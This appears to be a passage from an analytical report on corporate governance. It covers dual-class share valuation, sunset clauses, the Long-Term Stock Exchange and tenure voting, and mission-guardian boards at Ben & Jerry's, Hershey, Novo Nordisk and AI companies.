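An average across dual-class companies of all ages may hide the most important pattern, which is how their valuation changes as they age. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022) studied 695 companies that went public with dual-class shares between 1980 and 2019. They matched 563 of these with single-class companies in the same industry that were similar in size and profitability and had listed within two years of them.

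At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, compared with 2.81 for their matches, a premium of 14%. The premium faded, and from about the seventh year the dual-class companies traded at a discount. Without the matching, dual-class companies were worth less on average from the start, because they tended to be older and in different industries.

The early premium was concentrated in companies whose founder still had a top position and was 49 or younger. The later discount was associated with founders and other insiders selling shares. Insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 35% within about four years, and the gap between their votes and their ownership grew from 15 to 23 percentage points over eight years. By years seven and eight, companies where the gap had widened had lost about 0.5 of q relative to single-class companies. Companies where the gap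 had not widened had lost about 0.2, which could have been due to chance.

Cremers and colleagues think a dual-class structure protects a young founder's vision and later protects bad management. They admit that the premium could have another cause. Investors may be so keen on certain companies that they both overpay for the shares and accept founder control, and the premium then disappears as their excitement fades.

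Companies that switch structures offer a better test. The working paper *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2019, revised August 2026) uses data on 1,151 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2022. It compares 186 companies that adopted dual-class shares with companies that stayed single-class. The two groups' values had moved in parallel before the switch. In the year of the switch, the adopters' q rose by 0.21 relative to the others. It stayed higher for about five years, and after ten years the difference was essentially gone.

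Their explanation starts from a founder who fears that shareholders will remove him once his hardest work is done. Secure control encourages him to put more into the company, but it also lets him divert some of the proceeds to perks and pet projects. In their model the fraction he diverts grows with his time in charge:

fraction diverted after *t* years = *φ* (1 − e^(−*τt*))

Here *φ* is the largest share of profit the founder will ever divert, and *τ* is how fast he approaches it. Suppose secure control raises a year's profit from $100 million to $120 million. Other shareholders are better off that year as long as he diverts less than a sixth of the profit. If *φ* is 30% and *τ* is 0.1, he passes a sixth after about eight years. The share price would fall behind sooner, because investors would anticipate the later diversion.

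Parallel trends before a switch do not rule out every other explanation, such as a founder adopting dual-class shares just when he privately sees a great opportunity coming. As a check, Kim and colleagues used the New York Stock Exchange's refusal to list dual-class companies before 1986. Among companies on two other exchanges that adopted the structure in the early 1980s, q rose by about 0.28 more than it did among similar companies on the New York exchange. This result is reassuring, but it rests on only 22 switches.

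Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025) found something similar in 1930s Belgium. When parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, share prices rose at companies that had adopted the structure late and fell slightly at companies that had started out with it. Adams and Ferreira caution that reactions to a single law are hard to interpret because it affects every company at once.

### Research, takeovers and activist campaigns

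Google's founders said that extra votes would free them to invest for the long term. The evidence on research spending is divided. In *Incentives vs. Control* (2004), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick linked insiders' voting control to lower capital spending and lower combined spending on research and advertising.

Kim and his co-authors looked at results instead of spending. After companies adopted dual-class shares, other inventors cited their patents more often, and the increase lasted even as the rise in value faded. Citations fell after companies gave up the structure. Most of the gain came from companies that previously had no cited patents. An earlier version of the study reported that innovation weakened as dual-class companies aged, so the finding may depend on whether the study follows companies that switch or compares different companies over time. Neither version covers whether the inventions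 were good for the public.

The evidence on takeovers is clearer for young companies. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), whose work Adams and Ferreira review, matched each of 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with two single-class ones. Buyers acquired 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the single-class ones. Excluding acquisitions, both groups changed chief executives at about the same rate, 7% to 8% a year, and chief executives were just as likely to lose their jobs for poor performance in either group.

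Adams and Ferreira found much the same in their larger sample. Among founders who were chief executive when their company listed and later stepped down, those at dual-class companies left after an average of 5.2 years, compared with 5.4 years at single-class companies. They take this as evidence against the idea that founders use dual-class shares simply to keep their jobs.

But studies of chief executives' tenure don't measure the control that founders can keep after they leave the job. Page and Brin no longer run Alphabet day to day, but they still have most of its votes. In the matched sample used by Cremers and his co-authors, 88% of founders who had a top position when a dual-class company listed were still managers or directors eight years later, compared with 76% at single-class companies.

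Extra votes don't stop every takeover either. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) followed 142 established companies that adopted dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. By 2004 buyers had acquired about half of them, the same rate as for comparable single-class companies. A controlling shareholder may be willing to sell if the price is high enough.

Activist investors also target dual-class companies, even when they cannot win. Ma and Zhao (2026) found that these companies are attractive targets because activists' proposals are more likely to reach a vote, which helps the activists build a reputation. Field and Lowry (2022), who studied listings from 1988 to 2017, found that mutual funds are less inclined to support directors at newly listed dual-class companies.

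### How often companies give up the extra votes

Only 124 of the 695 companies that Cremers and his co-authors followed, about 18%, converted to equal votes within nine years of listing. The conversion rate peaked in years four to six and then declined, so the older companies, where the discount appears, were the least likely to change. Kim and his co-authors found that about 350 of some 1,150 companies converted over half a century.

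Founders are much less likely than corporate parents to give up their extra votes. Field and Lowry looked separately at companies that a parent corporation had partly sold to the public while keeping the high-vote shares. Within five years, 30% of those companies had moved to equal votes, compared with 6% of comparable dual-class companies without such a parent.

A founder may refuse to give up control even when equal votes would make his shares more valuable. Suppose he owns 10% of a company and equal votes would raise its value by $5 billion. He would gain $500 million and the other shareholders $4.5 billion. He will refuse if control is worth more than $500 million to him, and the more stock he has already sold, the less he stands to gain by agreeing. Founders' departures explain few of the conversions to equal votes. A founder or a controlling relative left top management within two years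 of the change in only 15% of the cases that Kim and his co-authors studied.

Researchers still disagree about whether conversion helps shareholders. Cremers and his co-authors found that q rose by an average of 0.14 in the year of conversion. In a more careful comparison of companies that converted with companies that did not, Kim and his co-authors found that the value of those that converted fell at first and then recovered. Even so, the share price reaction to conversion announcements was 5.2 percentage points better at companies that had been public for more than 12 years than at younger ones.

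### The argument over sunset clauses

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the best-known case against permanent founder control in a 2017 article. They argued that a founder's vision may deserve protection when a company goes public but becomes less valuable as the company matures. They also argued that a founder who sells shares loses less money from his mistakes, and that he has little reason to give up control voluntarily. They therefore proposed that extra votes expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. In later work, they found that about a fifth of the dual-class companies in a broad American stock index had a controlling shareholder with less than 15% of the equity.

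In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked the main American exchanges to require such a clause, with a limit of seven years. Some companies have voluntarily agreed that special votes can end. The founder's extra votes at Twilio, a communications software company, expired on schedule, and the special voting share that Anthropic's founders hold can also lapse.

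Opponents say a fixed date will often remove the protection while a company still needs it. R Street Institute's *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* (2019) called a mandatory seven-year limit "extremely unwise." Nobody can know at the listing whether year seven will fall in the middle of an expensive project that has not yet paid off. The estimates are also averages. Cremers and his co-authors cautiously favor a shareholder vote after seven years or more, but in two of their three additional tests the discount appeared only from the ninth year.

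Kim and his co-authors add that a sunset clause may do damage long before it takes effect, because a founder who knows he will lose control has less reason to commit himself. They found that conversion did not change the value of companies with sunset clauses, and concluded that those founders had been less motivated from the start. A simpler possibility is that the share price already reflected the conversion, because investors knew it was scheduled.

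The sunset clause could be tied to an event instead of a date. The legal scholar Marc Moore prefers clauses that end the extra votes when the founder transfers the shares, so that heirs or buyers don't get his power. But a founder who never transfers them can keep control for life. In the earlier version of their study, Kim and Michaely found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had sunset clauses, but the controlling shareholder could avoid triggering most of them.

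These sunset clauses have a further drawback for a company with a public mission. They protect investors from a founder who has stayed too long, but give the public no protection from investors. When the founder's extra votes expire, power passes to the shareholders, who may care less about the mission than the founder did.

Even a fixed end date may not be final, because companies can ask their shareholders to extend it. *Extending dual-class stock* (Berger, Fisch and Solomon, 2024) reports that Delaware courts have recently applied a demanding fairness standard to such extensions. The advertising technology company The Trade Desk nevertheless defeated a court challenge to its extension. Berger's law firm had represented the company's founder.

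## The Long-Term Stock Exchange and votes that grow with holding time

The shareholders who gain power when a founder's extra votes expire may include people who bought their shares last month. Eric Ries, a technology entrepreneur, wanted companies to have more patient shareholders and to give them more say in return for their patience. He proposed a new kind of stock exchange in the last chapter of *The Lean Startup*, his 2011 book about building new companies. According to the Long-Term Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Ries believed that the focus on quarterly earnings often forces innovative companies to neglect everyone except their shareholders.

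### The plan for growing votes

Ries's early plan relied on tenure voting, which gives shareholders more votes the longer they hold their stock. According to a Wilson Sonsini white paper, supporters want long-term shareholders to have more power over corporate decisions.

In December 2017 Ries's company and IEX, a small American exchange, announced a plan to list companies under special rules. According to the journalist McCrank, directors would receive more of their pay in stock tied to long periods, and shareholders would gain votes over time. A notice from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American exchanges, shows that IEX meant to admit only companies that were just going public. Each company would have had to explain its voting rules in plain English on its website.

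The restriction to new companies probably reflected the exchanges' own voting rules, which bar listed companies from introducing votes that grow with holding time. Delaware law is more permissive. In *Williams v. Geier*, a 1996 case about the machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milacron, the state's Supreme Court upheld a tenure voting plan even though it concentrated votes in a controlling block. According to the legal site JD Supra, the court treated a fully informed shareholder vote for the plan as decisive.

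IEX withdrew its filing in 2018, saying only that it had consulted Ries's company and other interested parties. Ries then sought approval for his own exchange, which the SEC granted in May 2019. When the Long-Term Stock Exchange opened, it did not require tenure voting, the one part of the plan that would have shifted power between groups of shareholders.

### Five policies and no extra votes

Under Rule 14.425, the Long-Term Stock Exchange's distinctive requirement, each listed company must write, publish and maintain policies on five subjects, which the exchange summarizes on its website. The exchange filed the proposed rule on June 25, 2019, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change To Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019), and the SEC approved it later that year.

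| Subject | The principle behind the policy |
|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Consider a wider group of people who matter to the company's success |
| Strategy | Measure success in years and decades |
| Pay | Tie executives' and directors' pay to long-term performance |
| Board | Give the directors explicit oversight of long-term strategy |
| Investors | Engage with long-term shareholders |

Companies decide what the policies contain. The exchange says it avoided a "one-size-fits-all approach," which is sensible if a bank and a clothing reseller are both to join. But it also lets an AI company comply without promising to delay a dangerous model or accept a lower profit.

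The exchange's rules give no shareholder extra votes and do not prevent anyone from selling. A listed company's shares keep the same ticker symbol and trade at the same prices across all American exchanges, so an activist can buy them as easily as before. The company must still report earnings every quarter. Founders may keep supervoting shares, as the founders of the first two companies to list did.

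A company also does not have to leave its existing exchange. The rules would allow a company to list only on the Long-Term Stock Exchange, but in practice the exchange supports only companies that also keep a main listing elsewhere, such as on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. A company that leaves the Long-Term Stock Exchange, or is expelled for breaking the company's own policies, therefore loses almost nothing, because its shares keep trading where most of them already traded.

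The exchange does offer to help companies find patient shareholders. Its staff study how long fund managers have held their stocks and advise a company on which managers to approach. On its website, the exchange also cites a 2014 study by Robert Eccles and colleagues as evidence that companies pursuing sustainability over the long term have stock returns 4.8% a year higher. Even if that figure is right, the companies studied chose such policies years before the exchange existed, so it isn't evidence that listing there helps.

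### A short list of members

Twilio and Asana, which makes software for organizing work, became the first two members on August 26, 2021. The Long-Term Stock Exchange (2021) quoted Ries saying that the day began "the transformation to our capital market system." ThredUp, which resells used clothing online, followed in 2023, according to the reference site doc.surf. Bladex, a bank that Latin America's central banks set up to finance trade, joined later. By December 2026 Twilio had left, and the exchange's website showed only Asana, ThredUp and Bladex.

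The exchange has tried to attract more companies with free services. In December 2025 it asked the SEC to let it add new ones, and the SEC's *Notice of Designation of a Longer Period for Commission Action* (2026) gave the regulator more time to decide. In April 2026 the exchange began letting companies receive certain services for five years instead of four. The offer covers companies applying to list and existing members, according to PolicyRisk's *LTSE Hands Out Freebies to Lure Long-Term Stock Companies* (2026).

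Companies may decline the services. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2026), the exchange argued that investor relations take several years to build, but also acknowledged wanting to compete better for listings. It is hard for any exchange to be strict when companies can go elsewhere if it demands too much, and this one has very few companies to lose.

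Ries's exchange may have more influence on companies that never join it than on those that do. In September 2025 it petitioned the SEC to reconsider quarterly reporting, and in May 2026 the SEC proposed letting all public companies report earnings twice a year rather than quarterly, according to the Long-Term Stock Exchange's *LTSE Petition on Quarterly Reporting Reform Advances to SEC Proposal Stage* (2026). The change would give managers fewer earnings targets to meet, but it would also give outsiders less frequent information about companies that are spending enormous sums on AI. It would not change investors' voting rights.

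### A safety standard in search of AI companies

On December 1, 2026, the exchange proposed its first standards for AI safety. They would require an annual independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). These requirements go further than Delaware's requirements for public benefit corporations.

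No leading AI developer belongs to the exchange or has publicly said that it is considering joining. McQue reports that Anthropic chose Nasdaq for its listing in November. It could add the Long-Term Stock Exchange without leaving Nasdaq, and any other listed AI company could also add it. An outside examination might give investors and the public useful information. But a company that disliked the examiner's findings could leave, and the exchange would have no power over its board or models.

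The day before, Traders Magazine's *Texas Stock Exchange Files Proposed Rules to Raise IPO Standards* (2026) described the Texas exchange's plan to let companies adopt dual-class structures after listing. If the SEC approves both proposals, an AI company could choose between an exchange that asks for a yearly safety examination and one that makes it easier to strengthen insiders' control.

### Twilio and Asana

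Jeff Lawson, Twilio's co-founder and chief executive, had ten-vote shares that would expire seven years after the company went public in 2016. Twilio left the Long-Term Stock Exchange on December 29, 2022, six months before the expiry, so it is not a good test of whether a long-term listing can replace a founder's votes.

Twilio decided to leave the Long-Term Stock Exchange to save money. It had promised investors an operating profit, on its own adjusted measure, from 2023. After reviewing its optional spending, it decided that the costs of a second listing "were no longer justified" (Twilio, 2022). So the company gave up a listing meant to relieve pressure for short-term profits as part of an effort to become profitable sooner. It applied to leave by December 9 and expected to be out within three weeks.

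By then Twilio's shares had lost almost 90% of their value since early 2021. Lawson cut 11% of the staff in September 2022 and another 17% in February 2023, while he still had his extra votes. The company was already under pressure from its share price, much as Meta was in the same year.

The extra votes expired on June 28, 2023. Lawson owned less than 5% of the stock, so even with them he was never close to a majority in his last years in charge, but losing them made him easier to outvote. Suppose a founder owns 5% and everyone else has one-vote shares. With ten votes a share, the founder casts about 34% of the votes, and an opponent needs about 76% of the other votes to win. With one vote a share, the opponent needs only about 53%.

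Two activist investors pressed Twilio in 2023. Legion Partners wanted changes to the board and sales of parts of the business. Anson Funds wanted Twilio to sell itself or its data and applications division, which included Segment, a customer-data business that Twilio had bought for $3.2 billion in 2020. Twilio cut another 5% of its staff that December, mostly in that division.

On January 8, 2024, Lawson stepped down as chief executive and left the board. Khozema Shipchandler, who ran Twilio's main communications business, replaced him. That spring the company gave a board seat to Andrew Stafman, a partner at a third activist firm, Sachem Head. Twilio reviewed Segment and decided to keep it, so the activists did not get everything they wanted.

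The sunset clause probably made Lawson easier to remove, but a founder with a third of the votes, a collapsed share price and an expensive acquisition that had disappointed investors might have lost his job anyway. The shares rose substantially during 2024, so other shareholders had reason to be pleased with the change. Twilio had no public mission comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and the fight was about profit and strategy.

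Asana's shares also lost about nine-tenths of their value between late 2021 and early 2023, and it also cut staff, but the result was different. Its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had earlier co-founded Facebook, held supervoting shares and a much larger part of the company. In September 2022 he personally bought $350 million of new stock from Asana.

Votes alone would have let Moskovitz refuse outside investors' demands, but that purchase also let him supply money in their place. He announced in March 2025 that he would step down as chief executive, and Dan Rogers replaced him that July, while Moskovitz still held most of the votes. By December 2026 the exchange's website listed Rogers as chair as well and described Moskovitz only as a co-founder.

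Both companies had published long-term policies, and Asana stayed on the exchange while Twilio left. The founders' votes and wealth explain the different outcomes much better than the listings do. Few founders of AI companies could copy Moskovitz, though. His $350 million was less than 0.5% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in its stock market listing.

### Who gains when patience earns votes

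Tenure voting might have done more for Twilio than published policies, since the activists were recent buyers. How much it helps a founder depends on how many other shareholders also hold on. If a founder owns a fraction *e* of the shares, long-held shares carry *k* votes each, and a fraction *L* of all shares (including the founder's) has qualified for them, then:

founder's share of the votes = *ke* / (*kL* + 1 − *L*)

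The table applies this to a founder who owns 20% of a company and has held the shares long enough to qualify.

| Other shareholders' stock that has qualified | Founder's votes if long-held shares carry two votes | Founder's votes if they carry ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 71.4% |
| Half | 25% | 31.3% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

Tenure voting works just like dual-class shares if only the founder qualifies for extra votes, and it changes nothing if every shareholder qualifies. A company that sells a lot of new stock to pay for compute would move toward the first case for a while, because every new buyer starts with one vote a share. The founder's advantage would then shrink as those buyers became long-term holders, unless they sold or failed to register.

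Registering shares is much easier for families, founders and governments that have no plans to sell than for large funds. These funds usually hold shares through banks and other intermediaries, and many don't want to put them on a special register that makes them harder to trade or lend. An index fund may therefore hold a stock for decades and still cast only one vote a share.

#### France

France applied the idea nationally in March 2014 with a law named after the Florange steelworks. The law gave two votes to each registered share in a listed company once the same owner had held it for two years. Many large French companies already had such a rule. The others would acquire it automatically in 2016 unless shareholders rejected it by two-thirds of the votes cast at a meeting.

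The government presented the law as a reward for patient investors and then used it to increase its own power. It owned 15% of the carmaker Renault, whose board proposed keeping one vote per share. In April 2015, less than a month before shareholders voted on the proposal, the state spent about €1.2 billion to raise its stake to 19.7%. The new shares let the state block the proposal, which got about 60% of the votes, too few to pass. The state's long-held shares would therefore get a second vote. Renault's Japanese partner Nissan objected to the state's growing influence, and that December the state agreed to limit its use of the extra votes on most matters.

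Similarly, the billionaire Vincent Bolloré increased his stake in the media company Vivendi to 14.5% that spring. A shareholder proposal to keep one vote per share won about half of the votes, which was not enough to pass.

Marco Becht, Yuliya Kamisarenka and Anete Pajuste examined the wider effect in *Loyalty Shares with Tenure Voting*, using the change in the law as a natural experiment. They compared what companies' charters said before the change with what shareholders chose afterward. Most of the companies that had given each share one vote changed their charters to keep it that way. Investors who could reject tenure voting generally did, and companies tended to keep it where a large shareholder wanted the votes. This is good evidence about who wanted the extra power, but much weaker evidence about whether the companies that kept tenure voting went on to plan further ahead.

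#### Italy

Italy allowed companies to adopt tenure voting in 2014. A company could change its charter to give two votes to each share that an owner had registered and held for two years. Such a change normally needed two-thirds of the votes at a meeting, but a simple majority was enough until the end of January 2015.

The drinks company Campari approved the change three days before that deadline. Its controlling family owned 51% of the shares, so it could pass the measure without anyone else's support. If no other shareholder had registered, the family's share of the votes would have risen to about 67.5%, just above the two-thirds it would normally need to change the charter alone.

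*Bolstering Family Control* (2020), by Emanuele Bajo and colleagues, found that family-controlled companies were the main adopters of the extra votes in Italy. These families were already long-term owners who faced little risk of losing control, so the votes gave them no new reason to be patient. But the votes did let them sell some shares and stay in charge. With two votes a share, an owner needs only a third of the stock to cast half the votes if nobody else qualifies.

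An owner who sells shares under these rules at least loses the votes attached to them. Tenure voting therefore limits a founder more tightly than nonvoting stock, which he can sell without giving up votes. But Italy loosened the limit in 2024, after several large companies had moved their legal homes to the Netherlands, where owners could get even more votes. It allowed companies to add a vote for each further year of ownership, up to ten votes a share. If nobody else qualifies for extra votes, an owner who reaches the maximum needs only one eleventh of the stock to cast half the votes, the same fraction as with Google's ten-vote shares.

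## Boards and foundations that can overrule investors: Ben & Jerry's, Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Founder shares and tenure voting give power to shareholders, but an owner can also agree to share power over a company with directors it cannot choose or remove. The consumer goods company Unilever did this when it bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker, in 2000.

### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978. They sold shares to Vermonters in 1984 but kept control through a dual-class structure, and used the business to support causes such as livable wages and sustainable farming. By 1999 the stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and buyers were interested. Vermont had amended its law in 1998 to let directors of listed companies consider the community and the benefits of staying independent, so the directors probably had more freedom to refuse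 the best offer than in the popular story, which holds that the law forced them to accept it.

They sold, but on unusual terms, which Fried and Reiter describe using the merger documents. The new board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two, one with the chief executive it appointed. The nine independent directors elected one another, and only a majority of them could remove one.

| Matter | Who had the power |
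|---|---|
| Finances, operations and the choice of chief executive | Unilever |
| The "historical social mission" | The board, working with the chief executive |
| Licensing and use of the brand name | The chief executive, but the board could block uses it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand's integrity |
| Charitable giving | The board |

The board had no staff or operating budget of its own. Everyone who worked at Ben & Jerry's answered, directly or indirectly, to the chief executive.

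For about 20 years, Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disputes private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, Unilever dropped the idea after the directors objected that the closure would devastate the local economy. If that account is right, the board could sometimes change an expensive business decision without going to court.

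### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held the license to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold it in the territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022.

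Unilever had objected to the decision. Its chief executive at Ben & Jerry's added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement," but the board, led by Anuradha Mittal, told NBC that the promise did not reflect its position. The promise was also hard to reconcile with the decision, because Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers based on where they live.

More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Gioino puts the total at almost $1 billion.

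In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights to run the business, including rights to the Hebrew brand name. The board sued, arguing that Unilever had taken away the board's control over the brand. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. It also promised to buy from Palestinian almond farmers, and later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

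The settlement soon failed. Unilever rejected the groups Mittal picked, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding payments and blocking its statements on Gaza. The board later added a complaint that Unilever had blocked a statement on President Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company.

### The directors lose their seats

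Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. A nine-year term limit added to Ben & Jerry's bylaws at the same time counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight sitting directors had left and that the two who remained had links to the owners.

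Only months earlier, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) had concluded that the board's composition was "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission far better than contractual promises. That was a fair reading in spring 2025, since Unilever had fought the board for almost four years without removing any of its independent directors. But the owner did not need the power to dismiss directors once it could change the rules on who was eligible to serve.

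On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' suit and part of an eighth. He found that their powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue their claims over missed payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The founders had negotiated real powers for the board in 2000 but had not clearly secured its right to defend them in court.

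Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace its charitable foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen called the appointments improper, while the company said they followed the merger agreement. The existing foundation, which used to receive about $5 million a year, plans to suspend its work at the end of 2026 unless a court intervenes in its favor, according to FoodBev Media's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations amid Magnum Ice Cream Company dispute*. Magnum has accused Mittal of abusive and unprofessional conduct, and she is suing both companies for defamation. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reports that Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December.

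### Did the guardians do more harm than good?

Fried and Reiter conclude from this history that mission guardians answer to nobody and can't be paid for results, because nobody can measure the good of society the way one measures profit. Guardians may therefore hurt investors and also defeat their own purpose, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble." At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and Zinger went from licensee to permanent owner of the business that the board had wanted to shut down. Fried and Reiter count the firing of Altman at OpenAI as a second case. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes that the paper covers.

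The claim about Unilever's losses is the weakest part. The paper puts the fall in Unilever's value at almost $10 billion, about 6% of a company worth some $150 billion. But the shares fell that far on July 22, the day Unilever published disappointing results and three days after the announcement on Israel. A news report that the paper cites for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. That period seems to include January 2022, when investors reacted badly to Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for the consumer health business of the drugmaker GSK. The bid also helps explain why Unilever's chief executive left.

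The costs that clearly trace back to the board are much smaller. Unilever committed about $25 million over ten years in the settlement, and it also had legal fees, lost management time and some damage to its reputation. Pension funds sold less than 1% of Unilever's stock, and other investors bought those shares. The board may have cost Unilever a good deal more than $25 million, but we can't work out how much from the fall in the share price.

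The charge that the directors defeated their own mission is stronger, though it depends on what would have happened if they had done nothing. Zinger would presumably have renewed his license and kept selling in the settlements. Those sales predated the directors' decision, which took away their chance to end the license later. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that taking a public stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. They also doubt that the decision fell within the company's mission, since the charter called that mission "nonpartisan" and the 11 priorities listed in 2000 concerned things like sustainability and charity.

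Fried and Reiter find only three companies that combined outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's investors can end its trust, so only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not dismiss. Both had a crisis, but two cases are weak evidence of how often such arrangements fail. If half of them eventually failed, two chosen at random would both fail a quarter of the time. Fried and Reiter call guardians risky for investors but do not claim that they always fail, and that conclusion seems right.

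The boards of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI both had the formal power to make their decisions but depended on other people to carry them out. Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's managers and money, much as OpenAI's staff and Microsoft controlled what OpenAI's board needed.

### Hershey and the sale that a state stopped

In 1918 Milton Hershey, who had no children, gave his stock in the Hershey chocolate company to a trust that supports a school for poor children. The trustees choose their own successors. The trust's shares carry ten votes each, so by 2002 it held about 77% of the votes with 31% of the stock. It can elect almost all of the company's board.

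In July 2002 news broke that the trustees wanted to sell Hershey, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. More than half of the trust's money was in the company, and a cautious trustee would normally spread the risk. Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, offered about $12.5 billion, and Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes jointly offered about $10.5 billion. Workers, residents of the company town and former students of the school protested. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, won a court order blocking the sale. On September 17 the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon it, and the stock fell to $65.

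*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), by the legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, used the share price to estimate that stopping the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust itself. This estimate is more convincing than the figures for Unilever because it adjusts for movements in the wider market and the news was specific to the sale. It does not include the jobs that a buyer might have cut.

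Hershey stayed independent because Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, stopped its trustees from selling it. He acted to protect the town, at some financial cost to the school that the trust exists to support. The attorneys general of Delaware and California now oversee OpenAI's Foundation. Fisher's intervention suggests that such officials can be powerful, but also that they may care more about voters' jobs than about a charity's stated mission.

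### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

The Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, which sells Ozempic and Wegovy, has a similar structure. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company through a holding company and casts about 77% of the votes, mostly with ten-vote shares that its charter forbids it to sell. The foundation's first objective is to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research. It also funds medical research and humanitarian work.

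In 2025 Novo Nordisk came under market pressure as the American company Eli Lilly won customers with rival obesity drugs. Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen by well over half from their 2024 peak. In May it announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had once run the company, began attending board meetings as an observer. By October the foundation wanted to replace more of the board than its members would accept. The company's chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors stepped down, and in November Sørensen became chair of both the foundation and the company.

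No outside shareholder could have forced or stopped those changes. The foundation's votes made a hostile takeover impossible, but they did not protect managers from commercial pressure from the foundation itself. It behaved much like an activist investor because it thought the directors had reacted too slowly to the American market.

Novo Nordisk's foundation also has money, which the Ben & Jerry's directors lacked. In 2024 its holding company bought the drug manufacturer Catalent for $16.5 billion and sold three of the factories to Novo Nordisk for $11 billion, so that Novo Nordisk could make more of its drugs. A foundation with that much capital can help a company grow without giving outsiders more control. Novo Nordisk could also more than double its number of shares by selling stock with one vote per share before the foundation lost its majority of votes, but it has been profitable enough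 not to need to.

### How foundation-owned companies perform

Foundations control many large companies in Denmark, including the brewer Carlsberg, so researchers there can study more than a few famous cases. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. A widely quoted Danish estimate gives them about a 60% chance of lasting 40 years, compared with about 10% for other companies.

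Some of that gap must come from selection, because founders usually leave a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, while the comparison group includes many young businesses that were always likely to fail. The difference in survival is still large, but it doesn't measure how much a foundation would improve a typical startup's chances.

Studies of profits mostly find that foundation-owned companies do about as well as others. This surprised economists, because the people who run a foundation don't get rich when the company does well. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen offered an explanation in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021). Among more than 100 Danish companies, the better performers tended to have more "managerial distance," meaning different people ran the foundation and the company. A separate foundation board can judge managers as an outside owner would. Sørensen's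 two posts reduce that distance at Novo Nordisk, as the overlapping boards do at OpenAI.

Like the research on dual-class shares, these studies measure only commercial success. They are good evidence that self-appointed guardians don't necessarily ruin a company, but not that guardians will give up profit for a mission.

### Guardians who do too little

Fried and Reiter point to a similar gap when they deny that Hershey and Novo Nordisk should reassure investors in OpenAI. Hershey's trustees have a duty to produce income for a school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation needs dividends to pay for research, so both causes benefit when the company earns more. OpenAI's Foundation is supposed to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, which may mean blocking a very profitable product. On this view, Hershey's trustees and Novo Nordisk's foundation have stayed on good terms with investors because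 they seldom had to choose between profit and mission.

The distinction is sound but less clear-cut than it appears in the paper. Hershey's shareholders lost a large premium in 2002 because a trust controlled the company, and Fried and Reiter concede in a footnote that the trust's interests do not completely match those of the shareholders. OpenAI's Foundation owns a large stake and, like Novo Nordisk's, gains from profit.

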